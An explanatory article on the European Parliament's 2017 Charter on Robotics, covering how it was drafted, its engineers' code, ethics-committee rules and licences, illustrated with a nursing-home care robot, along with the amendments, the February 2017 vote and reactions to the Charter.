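# The European Parliament's 2017 Charter on Robotics and its code of conduct for engineers

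## Why a parliamentary committee wrote a code for robot makers, 2015–2016

The Charter on Robotics is a set of ethical rules that the European Parliament attached to its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robots. It consists of a voluntary code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for the committees that review research on human participants, a "licence" for designers and a "licence" for users. The licences are lists of duties and permissions, and no authority issues or revokes them.

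Most of the resolution deals with matters other than the Charter, above all who should pay when a robot causes damage. The Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) prepared it. The rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and answers for it, was Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg. Her first version, the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), came out on 31 May 2016 and already contained the complete Charter, which filled about five of its 22 pages.

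### What the Parliament could ask for

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, which the Parliament and the Council of national ministers amend and adopt together. The Parliament has no general right to propose laws itself, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it ask the Commission for a proposal. Such a request needs the support of more than half of all members, not just of those voting. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons, as EUbusiness explained when the JURI report was about to go before the full Parliament.

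Delvaux used this procedure to ask for a directive, a type of EU law that each member state writes into its own national law. The case for acting at Union level was that member states were developing different rules for a technology that crosses borders. The United States, Japan, China and South Korea were also considering regulation or had begun it, and the European Parliament draft warned that without EU action, Europe might have to follow standards set by others.

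The Charter is in the annex to this request, among the recommendations on what the future law should contain, but its wording is weaker than that of the recommendations around it. Under the annex, an obligatory insurance scheme for liability "should be established", whereas the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) asks the Commission only to "take into account" the Charter's principles when it proposes legal acts on robotics. The Commission could therefore have granted the whole request and still written a directive with no code for engineers.

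Under the Parliament's rules of procedure, JURI, its legal affairs committee, is responsible for civil law, company law, intellectual property and "ethical questions related to new technologies", so it could handle liability and ethics in one report. The draft also contains an argument for addressing robot makers in particular. It starts from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. According to the draft, those laws cannot be converted into machine code, so they have to bind designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if they ever do.

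Some roboticists also wanted a European robotics charter. The Italian engineer Gianmarco Veruggio had called one essential in *Model behaviour*, and thought it was up to the scientists and technicians who understand the technology to face the problems it raises. Engineering and computer science degrees rarely include ethics classes, according to *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a Robohub opinion piece in favour of the code.

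### The working group and the foresight study

JURI set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015, with Delvaux in the chair. It also included members of three other committees: Industry, Research and Energy; Internal Market and Consumer Protection; and Employment and Social Affairs. The group was to exchange views with academic experts and "pave the way for the drafting of civil law rules", according to the European Parliament's *Working Group on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*; a code of ethics was not its main task. When EU Reporter asked about the coming draft, Delvaux named drones and self-driving cars as the urgent questions. JURI's chair, the Czech member Pavel Svoboda, did speak up for ethics, telling a hearing on 21 April 2016 that "values should be spread", as FinChannel reported.

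It is hard to say which experts shaped the text, because the explanatory statement in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* credits people "from very diverse backgrounds" with important contributions but doesn't name them.

At JURI's request, the Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) panel launched a study of the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", meaning networked computers, robots and artificial intelligence that act on the physical world. *How will robots change our lives* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the study, which looked ahead to 2050 and had three phases.

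In the first phase, a technical scan, specialists wrote briefing papers on where the technology was heading in seven fields: disability and daily life, healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, energy and critical infrastructure, transport, and community security. Each paper also listed likely social, economic, environmental, legal and ethical effects.

In the second phase, technical experts and social scientists turned the trends into scenarios to find out what might worry the public later. They looked especially for "soft impacts", effects on things like dignity or human contact that are real to the people concerned but hard to measure. Maastricht University's *STOA, European Parliament* records an "envisioning workshop" in Brussels on 14 January 2016, and the university's *STOA, European Parliament. Ethical aspects of cyber-physical systems* records a scenario workshop on 18 February.

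The third phase was called "legal backcasting". Backcasting means imagining a future and working backward to identify what would have to change before then, in this case which EU laws the Parliament would need to amend or review. This phase produced a briefing for members. According to European Sources Online, the briefing's premise was that technology now changes so fast that lawmakers have difficulty catching up.

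The method had a limit that bears on why anyone would write a code of conduct. According to the abstract of the chapter on security, *CPS for community security and safety* (Henshaw and van Barneveld, 2016), not every effect translates easily into legislation, because people dispute whether the effect is harmful, who should answer for it, and whether it is a public matter. If a care robot leaves an old man lonelier, for example, a legislator would struggle to define the offence. A code can at least encourage the designer to think about him, but a voluntary code leaves him without a remedy if the designer does not.

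### Who wrote it

Sources differ on who wrote the Charter. The resolution's recitals, the lettered reasons that precede its numbered demands, say it was drawn up "with the assistance of" STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit. The Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that Delvaux "actually wrote the charter herself", but its reporter had left several messages with her office without reaching her and may have relied on the name on the cover. Van Woensel and colleagues, who worked in the unit, also called the draft report "written by MEP Delvaux", though they meant the report as a whole. *European civil law rules in robotics*, a European Parliament study that JURI commissioned, credits the draft to the working group.

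These accounts can all be true, since a rapporteur signs a text to which officials and colleagues have contributed. It is unclear how much "assistance" covers. The May 2016 draft does not mention STOA, and the credit appears only in the 2017 version. When the unit's officials presented their work in the summer of 2016, they listed a study, a policy briefing and a short video, but no charter.

The wording of the draft nonetheless shows that the study reached the drafters before it reached the public. One recital states that "soft impacts" on human dignity may be difficult to estimate when robots replace human carers. STOA used the same term in its second phase, and the draft came out a month before the unit announced its results.

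The career of Mihalis Kritikos, an editor of the study and the unit's adviser on law and ethics, is further circumstantial evidence that the Foresight Unit helped write the Charter. He helped to draft more than 15 Parliament reports and resolutions, some of them on robots, according to a biography from IHU (2023). Sant'Anna Pisa notes that he had earlier been a programme manager for the Commission's own Ethics Review Service. Someone with that background would know how research ethics committees work, and the Charter includes a code for them. The likeliest account is that the Foresight Unit supplied a good part of the text and Delvaux adopted it as hers, but no document shows who wrote which sentences.

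The 2017 version adds that the ethical framework was "drafted in consultation with" a European research project on robotics and neuroscience, which the resolution does not name. The draft did not include this phrase, although the Charter's text hardly changed between the two versions, so the phrase is weak evidence that the project contributed to the original.

### Four principles from medicine

The engineers' code is built on four principles from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. In 1979 a United States commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on human subjects: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In the same year the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook for medicine at large. They separated the duty not to harm from the duty to do good,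 and spoke of respect for autonomy instead of respect for persons. Medical students still learn the resulting four principles.

In a hospital, the meaning of each principle is fairly plain. Beneficence means that a doctor recommends the treatment that will help the patient most. Non-maleficence means that a surgeon declines an operation that is more likely to injure than to cure. Respect for autonomy means that a patient who understands the consequences may refuse a blood transfusion. Justice requires a transplant service to allocate scarce kidneys by need, not wealth.

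The Charter uses all four names without citing a source. It defines autonomy as a person's ability to make an informed, un-coerced decision about the terms of dealing with a robot, which is close to a patient's informed consent. Elsewhere in the same European Parliament draft, "autonomy" means a robot's capacity to act without outside control. Justice covers the fair distribution of the benefits of robotics, particularly affordable robots for homecare and healthcare, an example still tied to medicine.

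The other two principles changed more when the Charter adapted them from medicine. There they bind the doctor, but the Charter applies them to robots, which "should act in the best interests of humans" and "should not harm a human". This sounds a good deal like Asimov. Yet just before the list, the Charter says that humans, not robots, are to be treated as the responsible agents. An engineer can reconcile the two by reading "robots should not harm" as "build robots that do not harm", but the Charter does not spell this out.

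The draft's main text bases the framework on only three principles, beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, while the annexed code also includes justice. The main text mentions justice further down, among values from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The 2017 resolution made the two lists match.

### Earlier codes for roboticists

By 2016 several people had already proposed rules for people who make robots. In 2009 the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics" in reply to Asimov. In 2010 a group working with the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of British robotics, drafted five Principles of Robotics. Worcester Polytechnic Institute, an engineering university in Massachusetts, had a code of ethics for robotics engineers from the same year. The wording of Murphy and Woods's laws and the five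 principles, as given in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), is close to the Charter's in several places.

| Earlier text | Its wording | The Charter's wording |
|---|---|---|
| UK Principles, no. 2 | "Humans, not Robots, are responsible agents" | "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents" |
| UK Principles, no. 3 | "designed using processes which assure their safety and security" | "designed using processes which ensure their safety and security" |
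| UK Principles, no. 4 | "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" | "deceive or exploit (vulnerable) users" |
| UK Principles, no. 4 | "their machine nature should be transparent" | "identifiable as robots when interacting with humans" |
| Murphy and Woods, first law | "A human may not deploy a robot without" | "may not deploy a robot without" |

The second row is the strongest evidence. The two phrases differ by one verb, and both texts introduce them by calling robots products, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. The last row is weaker evidence because the sentences diverge after the shared words. Murphy and Woods go on to demand the highest legal and professional standards, while the Charter demands "safety, efficacy and reversibility". The fourth row shows a shared idea in different language, which any two groups might reach on their own.

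The Charter omits much of what the earlier texts contain. The British group allowed robots designed to kill or harm "in the interests of national security", whereas the Charter forbids users to turn any robot into a weapon, without exception. The British group also wanted each robot to have a person legally responsible for it, which the Parliament dealt with under liability. The Charter leaves out Murphy and Woods's other two laws, on how a robot responds to people in different roles and how it protects itself.

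The Charter shows signs of having been pieced together from other texts. The licence for designers addresses its reader as "you" throughout, except in one sentence about what "a robotics engineer" must do and may not do. That sentence resembles Murphy and Woods, and its first half also appears in the engineers' code. Another passage protects "research participants/human subject/an experiment, trial, or study participant or subject", as if someone had pasted in alternatives and never chosen between them.

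The research ethics passages probably have different origins. Universities and professional bodies such as the British Psychological Society had long had rules for studies on people, and the Charter's code for research ethics committees reads like a general text of that type. It mentions "robotics" only once, in a line about the expertise that members should have. The drafters did not name a model for this code or the engineers' code. The European Parliament draft comes closest to acknowledging one in a remark that the framework should rest, among other things, on "existing ethical practices and codes".

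## What the Charter says

The adopted Charter opens with four introductory paragraphs, followed by the engineers' code, the code for research ethics committees (RECs) and the two licences. To see what the text would mean in practice, suppose a small company builds a wheeled care robot that reminds nursing-home residents to drink. The robot uses a camera to find its way and recognise residents, and the company wants to test it for a month in a home where some residents have dementia.

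A real trial in a nursing home in Lleida, Spain, in July 2024 came close to this. *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* (Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the robot used, which had a camera and microphone. Six times a day, it encouraged residents to drink, then reminded staff to serve the drinks and record the amounts. The researchers followed data protection law and the Declaration of Helsinki, a set of international rules for medical research, so their choices can be compared with the Charter's demands.

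### The engineers' code

The code describes itself as voluntary and covers all research and development in robotics. It addresses funding bodies, research organisations and ethics committees as well as engineers. Much of it is nonetheless worded as requirements: privacy "must always be respected", engineers "guarantee" transparency, and designers "will comply" with requests to destroy data. The code does not explain how an engineer would sign up to these duties, or what would happen if they then broke them.

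Some passages read like instructions for a code not yet written. For example, the rule on responsibility begins "Such a code should consider humans, not robots". According to the introduction, there is a procedure for resolving ethical dilemmas, but the Charter contains none, unless this means review by an ethics committee.

Under the code, public and private funding bodies should ask for a risk assessment with every application for robotics research. A company developing a care robot would therefore have to consider risks such as falls, filming and loneliness among residents when it applied for funding. The code does not say what the assessment must contain or whether a funder should reject a project that looks dangerous.

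If the robot rolls into a resident's walking frame, the company cannot blame the machine, because the Charter's rule is that humans are the responsible agents. The rule doesn't determine whether the programmer, the company or the nursing home is responsible. The Charter leaves such questions to the law, which the code is meant to complement.

The four principles are fairly easy to apply to the care robot one at a time. Beneficence is a reason for the robot to remind a forgetful resident to drink, and non-maleficence is a reason to keep it slow. Autonomy means the resident has a say in when the robot may approach her. Justice requires a price that ordinary care homes can afford. *What helps, what hinders?* reports on focus groups about a robot for group therapy with dementia patients. It sorts people's concerns under the same four principles and includes respect for patients who refuse the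 robot under autonomy.

The principles can also conflict when someone refuses a robot's help. If a resident who has drunk very little all day tells the robot to go away, beneficence favours another reminder to drink, while autonomy favours leaving her alone. According to the Charter's introduction, decisions should follow a "pre-set hierarchy of values", which would settle such conflicts, but the Charter does not provide one. Paragraph 13 of the European Parliament resolution lists more than a dozen principles and values without ranking them. The sentence that mentions the hierarchy also calls for adjustments "on a case-by-case basis", so even a published ranking would need rules on when to depart from it.

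The code lists eight headings after the four principles. Under *fundamental rights*, research should serve the well-being and self-determination of individuals and society, and respect people's physical and psychological autonomy. *Precaution* refers to the precautionary principle, which holds that possible serious harm justifies protective measures before anyone has proved the harm. The company would therefore limit the robot's speed near frail residents without waiting for someone to fall. The code also calls for precautions to be proportionate and to leave room for progress, so the mere possibility of a fall would not justify cancelling the test.

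*Inclusiveness* gives everyone concerned by the research access to information and a part in decisions. In the nursing home, that would include residents, relatives, carers and probably the cleaners who work around the robot. The code does not specify whether they can veto a decision.

Under *accountability*, engineers are responsible for the social, environmental and health effects of robotics on "present and future generations". This is a very broad responsibility for someone who programs a robot to remind people to drink, and the code doesn't specify to whom the engineer must answer. The *safety* heading is more practical. It requires engineers to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment, as the code of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, already did. For example, if a company discovers that its care-home robot cannot detect a walking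 stick on the floor, it has to tell the home.

### Reversibility

The most technical passage in the Charter is under the heading *reversibility*. Two of its sentences are almost identical to sentences in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, a robotics paper by Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl (2007).

Kruusmaa and colleagues tried giving a robot one general rule, to avoid actions that it cannot undo. Engineers usually write a separate rule for each danger, such as not driving into walls or not falling down stairs. Under the general rule, the robot should stay away from the stairs because it does not know how to climb back up, and it should not push a door shut if it does not know how to open it.

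To follow this rule, the robot needs a reversibility model, which lists the actions it should be able to undo and the action that undoes each one. The robot's state is its sensor readings at a given moment. If action *a* takes the robot from state *s* to state *s′*, the model pairs *a* with a reverse action, *ā*, which should take it from *s′* back to *s*. Because real sensors are inexact, the robot only has to get within a small distance, *ε*, of *s*. The researchers measured this distance by adding up the differences between the old and new sensor readings.

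In one example from the paper, a robot with a distance sensor on its front rolls forward 10 units and then back 10.

| | Reading at the start | After rolling forward | After rolling back | Difference from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 15 units away | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Object 8 units away | 8 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

In the second case the robot hit the object and pushed it 2 units. It cannot pull the object back, so if *ε* is smaller than 2, the reversal has failed and the robot removes that action from its model for that situation. It learns not to push things without being given a definition of a collision.

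Kruusmaa and colleagues tested the idea on a real robot about 7 cm across, with eight distance sensors. They compared it with a standard learning program that received a penalty for every collision. When the robot could only move forward and back, both methods predicted about 80% of collisions and non-collisions correctly within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both needed around 2,000 steps. The reversibility method failed to detect a problem when the wheels got stuck on the uneven floor. The robot ended up exactly where it had started, so its actions counted as perfectly reversible. The method would make the same mistake with a care robot that was jammed in a doorway and blocking a resident.

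Gavšin, one of the three researchers, gave reversibility a smaller role in a later thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions* (2011). Designers would write ordinary safety rules for the situations they could foresee, and the robot would use reversibility only when no rule applied.

The Charter's licence for designers forbids them to deploy a robot without safeguarding the "reversibility of the operation of the system". A care robot cannot fully comply, because nobody can undo a drink that a resident has swallowed or a picture that a stranger has seen. The engineers' code also combines two features that could be built separately. The first is a reversibility model, which helps a robot avoid actions it cannot undo. The second is meant to let users return to the "good" stage of their work, which sounds like the undo button in a word processor.

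### Consent, privacy and acceptable risk

Under its *privacy* heading, the engineers' code states that informed consent "should be pursued and obtained prior to any man-machine interaction". This is the code's least workable rule. In a care home trial, the company can explain the robot to residents in their rooms beforehand. But in the corridor the robot will encounter visitors, delivery drivers and residents who have forgotten the explanation, and it cannot ask for their consent without already interacting with them. A sign at the entrance would inform visitors, but walking past it does not mean they have consented.

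The code also leaves unclear what counts as an interaction. *Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024) describes a plant-watering robot that the team tried out in a university lobby and a care home for people with dementia. They wanted people to watch the robot rather than deal with it directly. If watching is an interaction, the team would have needed consent from everyone who crossed the lobby. If it is not, the consent rule would not stop a robot with a camera from filming the same people, although the code's other privacy rules would still apply.

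Riek and Howard had already proposed a more workable rule in their 2014 paper *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession*, which was that designers should facilitate consent as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow. They accepted that consent would often be unrealistic, such as when a customer can only get a service through a robot, and argued that designers must then take more responsibility for managing the risk. The Charter's drafters probably knew this rule, since several lines of the Charter's licences closely resemble Riek and Howard's, but the Charter's consent rule has no such qualification.

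Residents with dementia raise another difficulty, because the engineers' code calls for "valid consent" without saying who may give it for someone who cannot. In Lleida, legal representatives signed for residents where necessary. *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* describes Swedish homes where 44 of about 50 residents had cameras in their rooms. Staff obtained the residents' written consent before installing them, although most residents had some cognitive impairment. The company could copy the Lleida procedure, which the Charter does not include.

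The code also requires engineers to guarantee that individuals are not personally identifiable, except in exceptional circumstances and with clear consent. But a care robot needs to identify people every day. Some residents have trouble swallowing and need thickened drinks, so a mix-up could be dangerous. The Lleida robot's screen showed staff a photograph of each resident, used with consent. The robot used its camera only for navigation and stored no video or sound.

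Storing nothing protects privacy but makes accidents harder to explain. Paragraph 12 of the European Parliament resolution recommends that advanced robots carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the robot's decisions, and the licence for designers says decisions should be traceable. But the engineers' code tells designers to comply with "any requests" to destroy related data, without specifying who may make them. If the care robot knocks a resident over and somebody asks the company to delete the recording, the duty to delete it conflicts with the duty to explain the fall. The missing hierarchy of values would also help resolve this conflict.

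Under the last heading, *maximising benefit and minimising harm*, researchers should seek benefits at every stage, avoid harm to participants, and manage risks that are an unavoidable part of the research. Participants should normally face no more risk than in everyday life. This limit is sensible, but the code then explains it as no risks "greater than or additional to" the usual ones. A wheeled robot in the corridor is an additional risk, however small, so a literal reading would rule out the trial if the word "normally" did not allow exceptions.

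### The code for research ethics committees

The Charter's second part begins with three principles for research ethics committees, which examine studies before they start and can refuse approval. Reviewers should be independent of the researchers and free of conflicts of interest, they should have the right expertise and training in ethics, and their procedures should be open to scrutiny.

A committee should protect participants' dignity, rights and welfare, but it also has to consider the researchers' safety, the interests of other people affected and the proposal's scientific merit. If a proposal falls short, the committee should recommend improvements. For the care robot, it might ask how the company will notice distress in someone who cannot complain, and whether a month is long enough to learn anything useful.

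Under the code, a research ethics committee should include men and women, people with experience of robotics research, at least one specialist in ethics, and lay members. When the research concerns health or social services, the committee should also include people who use those services, so the care-robot committee would need someone who receives care. In Lleida, a hospital's research ethics committee for drugs gave approval. Such a committee knows a lot about frail patients, but under the Charter it would also need members with experience of robotics research.

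After approval, research organisations should monitor each study until it is finished, and monitor risky studies more closely. If a report raises serious concerns, the committee should request a full account and review the study again. If researchers are acting unethically, it should consider withdrawing approval, and the research "should be suspended or discontinued". For example, if carers reported that the robot kept waking residents at night, the committee could request an account and, if the company carried on, stop the trial.

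The code for research ethics committees is the only part of the Charter in which a named body can stop anything. The Charter creates no committees, so their power comes from their own institutions or from national law. The code is written mainly for institutions that review research by their own staff. A small company may have no committee and would have to find a hospital or university willing to review its trial. The committee has no further role once the research is over and the robot is on sale.

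### Licences without an issuer

Unlike driving licences, the Charter's licences have no issuer, examination or penalty. Paragraph 11 of the resolution calls them "model licences", so they could be templates for contracts, like the terms that come with software. A manufacturer could then put the user's duties into a sales contract and enforce them in court. But the Charter doesn't specify who would grant the licence to whom, and a contract between seller and buyer would hardly explain a licence for designers.

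The licence for designers has 13 lines, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | What designers should do | In the nursing home |
|---|---|---|
| Values and law | Take account of European values and the need not to harm, deceive or exploit users; keep the robot's operation within ethical and legal principles | The robot does not frighten residents into drinking |
| Safety | Use trustworthy design for hardware, software and data; fit obvious kill switches; ensure safety, efficacy and reversibility before deployment | A carer can stop the robot at once |
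| Explanation and prediction | Make decisions traceable; build tracing tools for experts, operators and users; aim for maximal transparency and predictable behaviour; analyse possible human and robot errors | A log shows why the robot passed one resident's door |
| Privacy and honesty | Build in privacy protection; make robots identifiable as robots | The camera does not store pictures of visitors |
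| Testing | Evaluate benefits and risks together with likely users; get a positive REC opinion before real-world tests | Residents and carers help to plan the trial |

The Charter treats kill switches and "opt-out mechanisms" as the same thing, although they do different jobs. A kill switch stops the robot for everybody, but a resident who only wants the robot to stay out of her room needs a way to opt out that leaves it running for her neighbours. Stopping a robot is also not always safe. One that is lifting a patient out of bed, for example, should not simply cut its power halfway.

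Whether a robot is "identifiable" also depends on who is looking at it. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes* reports that care workers worried residents with cognitive impairment might mistake PARO, a robotic companion, for a real pet. A label would not help those residents, though it would satisfy most inspectors.

Designers must also safeguard "efficacy", but the licence gives no standard for it. In Lleida, Vallès-Carvajal and colleagues found that residents on the two floors with the robot drank about 354 millilitres a day less than those whom staff reminded in person, after adjusting for earlier drinking and for how dependent the residents were. The study covered only four floors in one home, so something other than the robot may explain the gap. Still, the result gives a buyer no reason to expect that the robot will do better than a carer. The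 licence doesn't specify whether to compare the robot with a carer or with no reminder at all, and whether it is effective enough to deploy depends on that choice.

The last duty, a positive REC opinion, goes further than the ethics committee code, which concerns research with human participants. The licence also requires a positive opinion for any test in a "real environment", even of a farm robot in an empty field, and for involving people in design. The company would therefore need approval before asking carers to comment on a prototype. Actual rules can be much looser. *Older Adults' Engagement and Mood During Robot-Assisted Group Activities in Nursing Homes* describes sessions with a small robot in 2019 that were exempt from formal ethics review under Swiss law. Residents received information beforehand and took part voluntarily.

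### The licence for users

The user's licence has eight lines, none of which defines "user". In the nursing home, the user could be the company that runs the home, the carer who operates the robot or the resident who talks to it. Two of the lines make most sense for the resident. They say that users may use a robot "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm" and may expect it to perform the tasks it was explicitly designed for. These sound like promises from a manufacturer, but no manufacturer makes them. The next line states that any robot may have limits in perception, thinking and movement, which makes the promise of use without risk harder to believe.

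Two other provisions fit the carer better. Users should respect people's physical and psychological frailty and their emotional needs, and should consider privacy, for example by switching off video during "intimate procedures". Riek and Howard had discussed the same precaution as a matter of design. Under the Charter, a carer who is busy washing a resident has to remember to switch off the camera, even though the company could have programmed it to turn itself off.

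The remaining three lines are prohibitions. One forbids users to collect, use or disclose personal information without the explicit consent of the person concerned. EU data protection law is more flexible. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in April 2016, consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. The others include a legal obligation and the protection of someone's life, though health data are subject to further conditions. If a carer finds a resident unconscious and the robot's records show that she has hardly drunk for two days, the regulation allows the carer to tell the ambulance crew. The licence, read literally, forbids this because the resident cannot consent. A sensible carer would tell them anyway, since the licence has no legal force, but a code meant to guide people should not advise against it.

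The licence for users also forbids any use that breaks ethical or legal principles and standards, which covers almost every kind of misuse without describing any. Its last line forbids users to modify any robot "to enable it to function as a weapon". This is the clearest prohibition in the licence, but it applies only to users who convert a robot, not to companies that build armed robots from the start. Those companies would fall under the licence for designers, under which they should "take into account" the need not to harm or injure users.

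## Amendments, the vote and the reactions, 2016–2019

The Charter that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 is almost word for word the one in Delvaux's draft of May 2016, although Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's records, lists 926 amendments to the report.

The adopted text contains a few additions. Under the draft's clause on fundamental rights, researchers were to work for the well-being of individuals and society. The adopted clause adds their self-determination and protects people's autonomy as well as their dignity. The licence for designers now lists both autonomy and self-determination among European values. The introduction now mentions a robotics and neuroscience project, and the resolution's main text includes the principle of justice.

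The European Parliament edited the text lightly and left obvious slips in place. In the jumbled phrase about harm to research participants, it only changed the slashes to commas.

### Kallas's amendments

Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal who later became prime minister, made the most thorough attempt to rewrite the Charter. She was in charge of the Industry Committee's opinion on the report. Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists 55 amendments in her name, seven of them on the Charter.

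| No. | Subject | Kallas's proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | When the Commission should consider the Charter | For non-legislative initiatives as well as legislation | For "legal acts" |
| 379 | Legal problems that the code does not replace the need to tackle | "Potential" ones | "Major" ones |
| 381 | Precaution | Retitle the clause "Innovation" and follow an innovation principle, while taking due precautions | Follow the precautionary principle |
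| 382 | Accountability | Engineers answer for following their profession's code of conduct | Engineers answer for social, environmental and health impacts |
| 383 | Privacy | Apply privacy by design and by default; delete data as the law requires | Guarantee that people are not identifiable; delete data on "any requests" |
| 384 | Risk | Balance assessing risks against taking them in order to innovate | Apply precaution and proportionality |
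| 385 | Licences | Add that they are not binding and should respect freedom of contract | No such statement |

The last five amendments failed. The adopted Charter keeps the wording that Kallas wanted to replace and has no statement about the licences. Amendment 379 failed too. Amendment 377 may have had some effect. The adopted phrase covers slightly more than "legislation" would, because the treaties count non-binding recommendations among the EU's "legal acts".

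Kallas's Amendment 381 would have made the innovation principle the starting point of the code. Under this principle, which industry groups had been promoting in Brussels for several years, lawmakers should consider how a rule would affect innovation before they adopt it. Unlike the precautionary principle, it has no basis in the EU treaties. Kallas kept the duty to take "due precautions", so the company with the care robot would still have had to slow it down near frail residents. In doubtful cases, however, her text would have given the company a better argument for going ahead.

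Her accountability clause was narrower than the original and easier to apply, at least for engineers whose profession has a code. It would have meant very little for the many programmers who belong to no professional body.

The privacy amendment would have fixed two of the Charter's worst rules. It would have replaced the guarantee that nobody is identifiable with a requirement companies can meet, privacy by design and by default, which means building protection into the product and collecting no more data than the task needs. It would also have made deletion follow data protection law, so a company could have refused a stranger's request to erase the recording of a fall.

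Amendment 385 would have made it plain that the licences bind nobody and that the parties may agree on their own terms.

Kallas had more success outside the Charter. She proposed that the Commission combine any new law with "non-legislative instruments such as guidelines and codes of conduct", and those words are in paragraph 51 of the resolution. She was therefore open to a code for engineers, but she wanted a looser one and wanted to delete much of the liability law that Delvaux had planned alongside it.

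### The vote of 16 February 2017

The European Parliament published two different results for the vote. Its legislative observatory, an online database that tracks each file, lists 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while a Parliament press release gives 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

The press release gives the correct result. The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of that day's minutes, records 396 votes for the resolution as a whole, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The figure in the database comes from a vote two lines higher in the table, on whether to keep the idea of strict liability in one of the recitals. Whoever filled in the database probably copied the wrong line.

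The mistake overstates the resolution's margin as 75 votes. Parliament had 751 seats, so the required majority of all members was 376 votes, and Delvaux got 20 more than that.

The minutes also record four separate votes on the annex, one for each principle in the engineers' code. The Liberal group (ALDE) had asked to split the text. The Socialists had asked for a roll call, so the minutes list everyone who voted.

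| Principle | For | Against | Abstained | Largest group among the opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 606 | 12 | 2 | Europe of Nations and Freedom (5) |
| Non-maleficence | 550 | 58 | 3 | European Conservatives and Reformists (45) |
| Autonomy | 507 | 70 | 35 | Liberals (54) |
| Justice | 515 | 68 | 31 | Liberals (54) |

All four passed easily. The Conservatives and Reformists accepted that robots should act in people's best interests, but most of them voted against the principle that robots should not harm a human. The minutes don't record why. Those members may have objected because an unqualified rule against harm would cover military robots, for which the British principles of 2010 had made an exception.

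Almost all the Liberals supported the first two principles, but the group opposed the other two, autonomy and justice. The justice principle includes affordable care robots, and a party that favours free markets may have feared price controls. The vote against autonomy is harder to explain, since that clause requires little more than informed consent. Kallas voted against both autonomy and justice, though none of her Charter amendments had addressed either principle.

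The Liberals also obtained a separate vote on the statement that researchers should "abide by the following principles", which introduces the list, and members kept it. Without it, the code would still have called for the highest ethical conduct from engineers, but it would have listed the four principles without stating that researchers should follow them.

Parliament kept one more ethical proposal in a split vote, by 456 to 143 with 30 abstentions. The proposal, in the main text of the resolution, calls for committees on robot ethics in hospitals and other care institutions to help with unusual ethical problems in treating patients. Such a committee could have dealt with the nursing-home robot after the trial, when the Charter's research ethics committees have no further role.

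The close votes were on other parts of the text. An attempt to delete electronic personality, a possible legal status for the most autonomous robots, failed by 285 to 313, so 15 members changing sides would have removed it. A call for a debate on new models of employment and a possible basic income lost by 286 to 328. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017), Delvaux was bitter about what the amendments had done to her text and blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

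### Reactions to the Charter

Supporters of the code often wanted different things from it. In the plenary debate the day before the vote, recorded by the European Parliament (2017), the Polish Christian Democrat Michał Boni argued that this was "not the time for strong regulation". He preferred soft law (rules without legal force) and cited the code as an example. He saw it as a reason to delay legislation, although the Charter rules out using the code as a replacement for law. In Greens/EFA's *Robots and artificial intelligence*, Max Andersson, the Greens' spokesperson on the report, welcomed a debate on "an ethical and legal framework".

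Alan Winfield, a British roboticist who had helped draft the UK principles of 2010, thought the code was the most important proposal in the report. He reasoned that engineering degrees included so little ethics that a code might be the first thing to make engineers think about the people who would live with their machines.

Robotics companies were more worried about the law than about the code. At a trade fair in Munich in June 2016, Patrick Schwarzkopf of the VDMA, Germany's engineering industry association, told reporters that the plans for electronic persons would be very bureaucratic and hold back the development of robotics. The industry had much less to object to in the code because it was voluntary and involved no register, inspector or fee.

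JURI also had expert advice on ethics from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. She completed a study for the European Parliament in October 2016, while members were still working on the draft, and proposed a set of principles to protect people from robots. Some, such as those on physical harm, privacy and manipulation, overlap with the Charter, but others go further. Nevejans wanted people to be able to refuse care from a robot, while the Charter provides only for an "informed, un-coerced decision" about the terms of dealing with one. Under her principle, a care home resident could insist on a human carer, and the home would have to provide one.

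Nevejans also wanted to prevent robots from dissolving social ties and to restrict technologies that enhance the human body. The Charter has no rule on either. Members did care about social ties, since they voted by 501 to 120 to keep a warning in the main text that replacing carers with robots could dehumanise care. They did not turn the warning into a duty for designers or users, although Nevejans's study was available three months before the vote.

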